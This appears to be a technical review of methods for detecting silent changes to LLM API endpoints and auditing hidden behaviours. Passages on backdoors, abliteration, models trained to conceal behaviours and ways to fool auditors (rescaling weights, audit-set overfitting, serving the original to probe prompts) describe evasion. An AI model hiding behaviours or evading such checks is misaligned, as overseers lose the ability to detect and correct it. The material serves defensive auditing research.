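Chauvin and colleagues make monitoring much cheaper by using log probabilities instead of sampled replies. As in their GPT-4.1 recordings, they send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output and the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. They repeat the request (ten times in their main experiments) and average each token's log probability. If a token is missing from a list, they give it the lowest value in that list.

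They do the same at a later date and calculate the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen and āᵢ is the average log probability of token i. If three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.40 and −2.60 and now have −0.55, −1.30 and −2.90, the absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, so S is 0.15.

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than the endpoint's usual fluctuations would explain. The tester pools all 20 responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S each time. If 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.15 or more, the p-value is 0.4%. The noise that makes identical requests return slightly different numbers also affects the random groups, so it does not cause an alarm by itself.

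Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to find out how small a change such tests can detect. They used it to make 58 altered variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, either ordinarily or with LoRA, using one real conversation per step. Others have random noise added to their weights or a fraction of the weights set to zero.

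The experiment compared each original with itself 1,000 times and with each variant 1,000 times. The score is the AUC, the probability that a comparison with a variant gives a higher test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
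| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall scores do not clearly separate them, but the methods differ in price and in sensitivity to the smallest changes. Log probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000. The algebra questions reliably detected a change only when one weight in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when half were.

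An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year on each endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter threshold when they monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. They compared adjacent windows of 24 hourly responses and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this monitoring would have missed many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory.

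They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. Nobody has confirmed what happened in these cases. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of those two, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

A betting test like Richter and colleagues' also allows repeated checks without accumulating false alarms. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies one to endpoints that send some requests to a different model. When 30% of the requests went to a model of another size from the same family, the test detected the substitution after about 28 queries on average.

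### When an endpoint returns only text

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested log probabilities from the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from dozens of providers, and only 23% returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this by looking for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens tie as the most probable. Suppose both tokens have a logit of 5.00, and an update raises one to 5.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need about 300,000 draws to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%, and a few draws are enough. If one token is clearly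 ahead, lowering the temperature makes a small change harder to detect, because the software draws the same token before and after the change.

Rounding and the usual noise make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those whose answers differ. They draw 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later checks take only three per prompt. On a larger version of TinyChange, the method achieved an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same price. The researchers identified eight changes in 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model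 with 14 billion parameters.

One-token prompts are easy for a provider to recognize, so a dishonest provider could answer them with the original model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead use ordinary user questions and send each to the endpoint only once. The auditor also runs a trusted copy of the model and draws 100 replies to each question from it. The auditor scores every reply by how far down the trusted model's list of likely tokens its words tend to fall, then ranks the endpoint's reply among the 100 local ones.

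If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so about 10 of 100 replies should rank in the top tenth. If 30 do, something is different. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test for uniformity, converts the whole set of ranks into a p-value. The method requires a trusted copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models or for auditors who have kept the version they audited.

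The rank test reliably detected hidden system prompts that made a model ignore its safety training. It did not reliably detect 8-bit versions of a Gemma and a Mistral model, and neither did the two tests Zhu and colleagues compared it with.

The results also help to explain why every method did poorly on LoRA in TinyChange. For one of the models tested, 16 steps of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 1,400 times as far as 16 steps of LoRA. But Chauvin and colleagues used a very low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA versions on 500 examples at a rate 100 times higher, and their test detected the change within the first pass through the data. Small LoRA changes are hard to detect, but the changes that providers make for a purpose may not be small.

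### What an alarm is worth

A significant result shows that the output distribution has changed, but it does not identify the cause or show that the change matters. In one of Zhu and colleagues' audits, model equality testing flagged a Mistral endpoint in every trial. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. Once the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

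Larger deviations do not reliably mean worse answers either. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six third-party services offering a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All six differed significantly from DeepSeek's own endpoint, but the size of the deviation had little detectable relation to accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions. With so few services, only a strong relation would have been detectable. Gao and colleagues found a moderate relation on programming problems, where the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

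Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, object to the standard itself. Honest providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so the same model legitimately has many output distributions. When the researchers recalibrated model equality testing and the rank test to tolerate these choices, neither test could detect a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to a different model.

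Their alternative relies on the fact that a provider's settings tend to shift all replies together, while a substitute model produces individual replies that the claimed model would find very improbable. The auditor fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for the common shift, then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost entirely missed one deployment of the claimed model's previous release when the replies were long, which limits its use for detecting updates.

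*KBF* (2026) describes another test built to tolerate differences in deployment. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried and rejected none of 16 unchanged models, though 16 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 17%.

Mei and colleagues have a point about tolerating some changes in settings when the goal is to certify decision logic. A different temperature changes the output distribution but nothing inside the model, so an alarm about it wouldn't show that the decision logic had changed. But someone must decide in advance which settings are acceptable, much as a tester who wants to show equivalence must declare a margin, and each setting added to the list makes real changes harder to detect. Even an acceptable setting, such as a new system prompt, can change decisions.

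Chauvin and colleagues have a more modest defense of sensitive tests. They present log probability tracking as a cheap test that can run all the time and trigger a more thorough investigation when the probabilities change. This is a good answer to the complaint that alarms are uninformative, since a test that costs 14 cents a year doesn't have to identify what changed to be useful. People who use regression suites can also use it to detect when an unreported update may call for a rerun.

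The absence of an alarm is a much weaker reason to skip the suite. Small LoRA updates and some compressed versions can pass unnoticed, and a provider could change how the model ends its replies without affecting the first token. Even a true bound on the difference per token only loosely limits the difference over long replies. If the next-token distributions differ by at most 0.001 at every step, the distributions of 300-token replies can still differ by up to about 0.26. An auditor who relies on the trigger should therefore also rerun the suite on a fixed schedule.

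### Making rare differences common

After an alarm, the auditor has to find out what changed, and the change may show up in only one reply in 10,000. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) offers a way to make such behavior more frequent. Goodfire, an interpretability company, runs both versions on the same text and exaggerates the difference between their logits before drawing each token:

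amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

Suppose the logit of a harmful token was 9 below that of the only alternative and is now 7 below. Its probability has risen from 0.012% to 0.09%, a change few tests would detect. With α = 1, the gap shrinks to 5 and the probability becomes 0.7%. With α = 2, the probability becomes 4.7%.

In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked about an unrelated marital problem, the model gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to one in 30. In another experiment, a model had a backdoor that made it repeat a hateful phrase whenever a trigger word appeared. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000, which amplification raised to one in 50. These results are encouraging, but the phrase already appeared occasionally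 without the trigger or amplification, and Goodfire acknowledges the need for better test models. If a backdoor left the logits unchanged until the trigger appeared, there would be no difference to amplify without the trigger.

Amplification shows that a behavior exists but greatly exaggerates how common it is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, try to estimate the real rate. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. The insecure version's running time depends on the codes, which can leak information about them. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically made this mistake in 2,000 attempts.

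The fine-tuning had suppressed the mistake, so the researchers amplified in the opposite direction until it was common, appearing in 124 of 1,024 replies. The token probabilities in those failures also show how quickly the failure rate changes with amplification strength. If the researchers assume that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly with that strength, they can extrapolate back to the models as served. For example, a rate of 12% that falls tenfold with each step would be 0.0012% after four steps.

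In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, including some rates below one in 10,000. One of the misses was about an eighth of the counted rate, and another was five times that rate. All the cases involved short pieces of code from versions of a single model. The auditor must also already know which failure to count.

Developers have begun to use amplification. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites, has a section on it. Outside auditors will find it harder, because both amplification and the estimates need full next-token probabilities from the old and new versions on identical text. Auditors can't get these if the endpoint returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, or if the provider has deleted the old version.

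## The case for comparing weights and proving limits on change

Regression suites and probability tests both work from samples, so they can always miss a change that affects only untested prompts. An auditor who has the old and new model files doesn't need to sample. If the weights are equal and the model runs in the same way, its decision logic is the same on every input, including prompts with a secret trigger. If the weights differ, the weight diff (the new weights minus the old ones) contains the whole change to the network, and it may be possible to prove a limit on what that change can do.

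People who take this view want a certificate to rest on matching weights or proven limits on change. This requires more from the provider, who has to hand over the weight files or help produce the proofs.

### Checking that the file is the same

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single bit of a weight file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An auditor can therefore record the weight file's hash at the audit and later check whether a file is bit-for-bit identical to the one audited.

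A matching hash shows only that the hashed file is unchanged, and LoRA weights may be stored in a separate file. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) point out that a provider can also change the precision of the activations, or of the cached attention keys and values for earlier tokens, without changing the weights. Two deployments with byte-identical weights can then compute different functions.

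A different hash shows only that something in the file changed. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, and the earlier networks f and g would have different hashes even though they agree on every input. Eamaz and Soltanalian found more such networks by testing all 512 possible 3 × 3 matrices of two-valued weights, each with 4-bit and 8-bit activations, on all 125 possible inputs. On one task, three of these 1,024 combinations behaved identically on every input.

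Hashes don't show who produced a file. To sign a model, a developer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the model is unchanged, because the developer can also sign a fine-tuned version and release it under the old name. An auditor's signature on a report that includes the audited file's hash is more useful for checking whether the model has changed.

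Neither check shows what is running on a provider's machines. Hardware attestation is meant to provide that evidence. Some processors hash the software they load at startup and sign the result with a key tied to the chip. If that software also hashes the weights and adds the result to the signed report, a customer can verify that a genuine chip loaded these weights with this software. The customer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The report also covers only one machine, so the customer still needs evidence that this machine answered the request.

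### Measuring a difference

If the hashes differ, the auditor can subtract the old weights from the new ones and describe the resulting matrices. Two measures of size are common. The *Frobenius norm* is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *Rank* is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to the matrix, so a LoRA update with eight columns in B has a rank of at most 8. *Sparsity* is how few entries are nonzero.

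These measures can disagree, even for 2 × 2 matrices:

| Weight diff (rows separated by a semicolon) | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Rank | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0; 0, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

The second diff has the lower rank but changes more of the weights, as a LoRA update can on a much larger scale.

### Proving that an update stayed within agreed limits

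Many providers won't show their weights to an auditor. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes a way around this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The auditor and the provider first agree on a policy that limits the norm, rank or sparsity of the change to each part of the model. The provider then publishes commitments to the old and new weights, which hide the weights but prevent the provider from substituting different ones later. Finally, the provider proves that the difference between the two committed sets of weights obeys the policy.

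In one of Shang and Chen's scenarios, a cloud service may make only LoRA-style updates of rank 4 or less, but secretly inserts a backdoor that needs rank 20. The rank proof is designed to expose this. It treats a matrix W as a polynomial in two variables, with the matrix entries as coefficients:

P(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ Xⁱ Yʲ

If the diff has rank r, its polynomial is a sum of r products, each a polynomial in X times a polynomial in Y. The provider commits to these smaller polynomials. The verifier picks a random point (x, y), the provider reveals the values of all the polynomials there, and the verifier checks that

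P_new(x, y) − P_old(x, y) = Σₖ fₖ(x) · gₖ(y)

where k runs from 1 to r. If the true rank is higher than r, no choice of smaller polynomials makes the two sides identical. Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree at a random point with a probability of at most D/q, where q is the number of values each coordinate can take. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, D is 8,190, while q in Shang and Chen's implementation has 77 digits. A cheat has practically no chance of passing.

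The test for sparsity works similarly. The provider commits to a list of changed weights, and the verifier checks that the list accounts for the whole difference between randomly weighted sums of the old and new weights. One such check misses an undeclared change with probability 1/q.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full proof is 3.8 megabytes. Producing it took 8.2 minutes with one high-end GPU, and checking it took about 310 milliseconds. A general-purpose proof of the same facts would exceed a gigabyte, according to Shang and Chen. They describe models of 70 to 500 billion parameters as an engineering challenge. They also prove that the size of a proof must grow in proportion to the number of weights unless the form of the change is limited or the proof relies on assumptions about what a cheat can compute.

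Shang and Chen's norm proof is weaker than they claim. The verifier gives every weight a random plus or minus sign, and the provider proves that the signed sum of the changes stays below a threshold. They repeat this check m times. The threshold is ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)), where ε is the agreed limit and δ the accepted error rate. With m = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the threshold is 4.6ε. Changing only one weight, by 4ε, always gives a sum of plus or minus 4ε, so the change passes every check even though it is four times the limit. Shang and Chen report that their prototype rejects any change more than 10% over the limit, but the published threshold would not achieve this. Their argument also takes an inequality that holds for the Frobenius norm and applies it to the spectral norm.

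The rank proof is exact, so rounding can make an honest provider fail it. If the provider adds BA to the old weights and saves the result at 16 bits, almost every entry picks up a tiny rounding error, and the difference between the two saved files almost certainly has full rank. Storing the LoRA weights separately would avoid this.

Shang and Chen allow providers to chain proofs from one version to the next. But ten updates of rank 4 can add up to a change of rank 40, so a policy meant to preserve an audit result should limit the total change from the audited version.

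### Whether a small update leaves behavior the same

A proof of this kind helps certify decision logic only if changes within the limits leave that logic roughly unchanged. Shang and Chen say that their proofs do not certify behavior, but they argue that the limits help separate harmless from harmful updates, because backdoors and the removal of safety training typically need larger or higher-rank changes than standard fine-tuning.

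Chauvin and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Each training step used one conversation, and the LoRA version trained only the attention layers.

| Training steps | Distance with LoRA | Distance with ordinary fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 | about 1,400 |
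| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 | 250 |

Chauvin and colleagues treat this distance as a rough guide to how hard a change is to detect. But log probability tracking can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, so output probabilities can differ even at a distance of about a hundred-thousandth. LoRA fine-tuning on 256 conversations also moved the model about as far as ordinary fine-tuning on one, though the 256 conversations may have taught it more.

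Distance also depends on which weights represent a function. The networks f and g compute the same function, but their weights are 5.6 apart. In the network with the idle hidden unit, if that unit's incoming weight and threshold are multiplied by 1,000, the outgoing weight has to change by only 0.1 instead of 100 to cause the same jump in the output.

Limiting an update's rank does not make it safe either. *Abliteration* removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by deleting one direction from its weight matrices. If r is that direction, written as a column of length 1, the edit to a matrix W is −r(rᵀW), which is a column times a row and so has rank 1. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) uses this fact to detect such edits, by checking whether a weight diff is concentrated in one direction. A policy that allows any update up to rank 4 would allow abliteration, which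 is the kind of change an auditor would want to stop.

The evidence on the size of weight changes is somewhat more favorable to Shang and Chen. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden commands to their software tools. The poisoned models scored about the same on standard tests as harmlessly fine-tuned ones, but their weights had moved further from the original at both model sizes tried, even after the same number of training steps. The harmless models were trained with the same recipe on the same data, minus the poisoned half. An auditor who could build such a model for comparison would already know which half was poisoned. Without that comparison, the distance is hard to interpret because all fine-tuning moves the weights.

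### Reading the difference

If the size and shape of a weight diff don't settle the matter, an auditor can try to find out what it does. One method relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with strength σ. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps only the strongest piece of each matrix's diff and adds it to the old model. The hope is that this piece contains the main behavior the model learned and that the weaker ones contain attempts to cover it up.

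*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a test of the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models built by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to admit it. Some models learned the behavior from documents describing it and others from sample conversations. In the test, each reduced model answered 15 prompts that invite a confession. GPT-5 then read the replies and made ten guesses at the behavior, and the test counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

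The success rate was between 85% and 98% for models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% for those trained on conversations, about the same as without the method. One likely reason is that the models trained on conversations seldom described their behavior even before they learned to hide it, so removing the concealment would rarely produce a confession. Before they learned to hide it, they confessed 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the models trained on documents.

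The tests also suited the method because every model had exactly one hidden behavior. Another model was trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that had scored its answers. Keeping one piece revealed none of these biases, and keeping two or three pieces revealed three of them. The researchers acknowledge that they have not confirmed their explanation of what each piece contains. Even when the method succeeds, the auditor is left with ten suspicions, up to nine of which are false.

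Some failures may be due to AuditBench itself. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, requiring each to show its stated behavior in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If a method finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

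These results may not require access to the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also describes a method similar to Goodfire's amplification of logit differences, and this method performed equally well. It also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the original model.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2026), Goel, Kim and colleagues train a model to describe its own weight diff. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a rank-1 LoRA that made it bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, whenever a message began with a secret three-digit code. Then they trained one further LoRA, the *adapter*, on 4,660 of these versions. With the adapter added, each version learned to correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They tested the adapter on the remaining 100 versions.

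A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For one Qwen model, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the same question without the adapter and 1.38 for letting another model guess from 20 ordinary conversations. The adapter was never shown the secret codes in use, and it still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message. These are impressive results for behaviors that ordinary prompts rarely expose. The experiments also supply thousands more examples of rank-1 updates that give a model a hidden behavior.

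The adapter's answers are reliable only for the kind of change it was trained on. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter that did well at recovering the headline behind a set of news stories. When they tested each adapter on the other's task, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, close to the scores without any adapter. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect therefore can't rely on either. The question also presupposes that there is a topic to name, so it would be worth asking an unmodified model too.

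A third adapter, trained to report the secret codes, got none of 100 right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behavior. They give the example of a program that outputs "yes" only if its input has a certain SHA-256 hash. Anyone who reads the code can see that the program can output "yes", but working out which input produces it is practically impossible.

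Someone can also hide a change by exploiting the fact that many sets of weights compute the same function. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests weight-based methods on a model with a backdoor about whales. The methods found the backdoor easily, but they failed after the researchers reordered the hidden units and rescaled them by powers of two, which does not change the function. They also failed when the researchers put the backdoor only into matrices that the methods did not examine. Methods that run both models on the same text, such as Diff Mining, were unaffected. A strict limit on the size of the diff would have blocked the first method of hiding the backdoor, because reordering the units changes many weights by large amounts, but it would also have rejected a harmless reordering.

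All these weight comparisons need the true old version. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the strongest directions of a weight diff to flag activations that suggest a backdoor is in use. Its method detected all five backdoors in one set of models when the old weights were subtracted. Without the subtraction, it still fully detected two but did no better than chance on another. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* reports that a provider can defeat its test without any training by naming an already abliterated model as the original. A hash of the original weights, recorded at the audit, would prevent this substitution.

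### Proving that two networks agree

An auditor would ideally prove something about outputs instead of weights. Formal equivalence checking aims to show that two networks, here f for the old one and g for the new one, satisfy

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a chosen region

A proof covers every point in the region but none outside it, so a proof for x from −9 to 9 would miss the toy network's jump at x = 10.

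Calculating each network's output range separately and then comparing the ranges works badly, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. In an example from *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020), f(x) = 2.1x, g(x) = 2x and x lies between −1 and 1. The outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1 in size. Paulsen and colleagues also tested two existing tools, and neither could prove that a network is equivalent to itself.

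The solution is to track the difference between the two networks directly, layer by layer. Suppose the old network computes 3·ReLU(2x) and the updated one computes 3.1·ReLU(2.1x), with x again between −1 and 1.

1. Before the ReLU, the new value minus the old one is 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the difference between the new hidden value h′ and the old one h still lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
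3. The outputs differ by 3.1h′ − 3h, which equals 3.1(h′ − h) + 0.1h. The first part lies between −0.31 and 0.31. Since h lies between 0 and 2, the second part lies between 0 and 0.2.

The total lies between −0.31 and 0.51, so the networks never differ by more than 0.51 in this region. Comparing the two output ranges would have given a limit of 6.51. The limit of 0.51 is exact, because at x = 1 the outputs are 6.51 and 6. The lower end of −0.31 is too cautious, and the usual remedy is to split the region and repeat the calculation on each part. If we split at x = 0, both outputs are 0 below that point, and the difference lies between 0 and 0.51 above it.

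ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 such properties for small networks that handle aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition. None of the other tools proved more than 413. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden units in six layers.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) improved on this with VeryDiff, a tool that tracks how the errors in different units relate to each other. On digit-recognition networks compressed by removing some of their weights, it proved 352 equivalences, twice as many as the next best tool. But the problem is coNP-complete, whether the auditor wants similar numerical outputs or only the same top answer, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

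Requiring the same top answer everywhere is usually impractical, because compression almost always changes some borderline cases. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring it only where the old network was confident. For a confidence threshold of 90%, for example, the top logit must lead every other by at least 2.2. They could prove this weaker property for much larger regions, although for three networks the proof held only where the old network was at least 99.99999% confident. Excluding less confident decisions is a serious limitation in an audit of decisions about people. The guarantee would not cover an applicant whom the old model rejected with 55% probability, who is among those most likely to get a different answer from the new model.

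*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extended VeryDiff to the related question of whether one network treats all pairs of similar inputs alike. The largest networks it handled had either 500 units in a layer or six layers of 50. Llama 3 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 459,000 hidden units in its feed-forward layers alone, and uses them again for every token. It also has attention, which multiplies activations by each other, and smoother functions in place of ReLUs. Choosing the region to check is also awkward, because a range of numbers around a prompt's internal representation consists mostly of points that correspond to no text.

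Existing proofs for language models cover much less. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) proves a limit on the error that two quantization methods introduce in a single layer, but describes guarantees on a model's accuracy as an open problem. Eamaz and Soltanalian certify changes to the output head, the final matrix that produces the logits. Their method finds weights that someone can delete or flip in sign, in any combination, without changing any prediction on a declared set of texts. To extend the claim to new text, they test fresh samples. If no prediction changes, the same 3/n limit applies as for a regression suite.

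### Proofs that cover only the audit's own data

A provider can also use a zero-knowledge proof to certify an audit result. The proof shows that the model behind a commitment achieved the reported accuracy or fairness score, without revealing the weights. This prevents the provider from inventing the score or submitting answers from a different model.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that many such schemes certify behavior only on a fixed audit dataset. The researchers engineered the training data to produce a model that behaved well on that dataset and badly elsewhere. With this attack, a model can be certified as more than 99% accurate even though it gets less than 30% right on fresh samples from the same distribution. The proof remains valid because the model did achieve the certified accuracy on the audit dataset.

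Auditors can guard against this by drawing the test data at random after the provider has committed to the weights. The provider then can't tailor the model to the test, and the usual statistical limits apply to the certified score. If the provider later releases a new version, the proof still refers to the old commitment, even if the change in weights is within an agreed limit on rank or size, so the auditor has to draw new data and test again.

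## The case for comparing internal representations

An auditor who has the weights of both versions can also run the two models on the same prompts and compare their activations. This shows what an update does inside the network on those prompts, which the size or rank of the weight diff does not. It needs no labeled answers, so the auditor can use any text, and a single score can summarize thousands of prompts. The comparison might also reveal differences that don't show up in the outputs, such as the one that let Lee and colleagues' bilingual model relearn Korean quickly.

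A useful similarity score should not depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the neurons. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a popular score, meets this requirement. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) uses CKA to guide training for low-precision models because it tolerates the rotations and changes of scale that quantization and fine-tuning commonly cause.

### From activations to a score

The auditor picks a layer and runs n inputs through the old version. Each input gives one row of an activation matrix X, which has a column for every neuron. A language model has activations at every token, so the auditor also has to choose a position, such as the last token, or average over all of them. The same inputs give a matrix Y for the new version. The auditor centers both matrices by subtracting each column's average, then calculates linear CKA:

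CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for Frobenius norms. The formula amounts to making a table for each version that shows how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and then measuring how well the two tables match. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no neuron in one version is correlated with any neuron in the other. Both tables are n by n however many neurons there are, so CKA also works for layers of different widths. Sheng and Lu could have used it on the two updates for which they could not compare activations directly.

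*Procrustes distance* rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Its square is

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where R can be any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the auditor first divides each matrix by its norm, d² lies between 0 and 2.

Neither CKA nor the normalized Procrustes distance changes if you reorder the neurons, rotate or reflect all the activations together, or multiply them all by the same number. Measures based on *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) stay the same under a broader set of changes, which includes any invertible linear transformation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues that introduced CKA, argues that such measures are meaningless when a layer has more neurons than there are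 inputs. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 prompts, some linear transformation will almost always turn one set of activations into the other exactly, so nearly every comparison gets a perfect score.

None of these measures is invariant to exactly the changes that preserve a network's function. For example, CKA is sensitive to rescaling individual hidden units. The earlier networks f and g compute the same function, but the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.83 on the inputs −4, 0 and 4.

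Ignoring reflections causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model accepts an applicant when its activations are positive along some direction, and an update flips the sign of the activations along that direction but leaves the later layers alone. Every decision reverses, yet CKA and CCA are still 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0.

Researchers need to ignore rotations when they compare separately trained networks because the networks' neurons have no common order. A fine-tuned or quantized model usually keeps its neurons in place, so an auditor can compare the old and new activations number by number. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison and notes that a pure rotation would leave centered kernel alignment (CKA) near 1, however far the similarity between individual activation vectors fell.

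### A high score after a changed decision

CKA can also miss a change that is not a rotation. Suppose a hiring model's activations vary in two uncorrelated directions. One reflects the length of the application and has a variance of 100. The other determines whether the model accepts the applicant and has a variance of 1. An update deletes the deciding direction by setting it to zero for everyone. Before the update, XᵀX is proportional to a matrix with 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Both YᵀX and YᵀY have 100 and 0 instead, so

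CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) · 100) ≈ 0.99995

The CKA score is almost perfect, even though the model has lost all the information it based its decisions on. CKA squares variances, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance counts for only a ten-thousandth as much. The squared Procrustes distance in this example is about 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 2, which is also easy to overlook. The average CCA correlation, however, falls from 1 to 0.5.

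Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, removed directions from the last-layer activations of BERT, an early language model with 768 neurons in each layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least. At each stage they measured how well a simple classifier could tell positive from negative movie reviews using what was left. They counted the change as detectable once the original and reduced activations differed by more than those of two BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

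| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier was 80% accurate before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing. CCA was the most sensitive measure here, but it also varied strongly with the random starting weights. By that measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of the other model.

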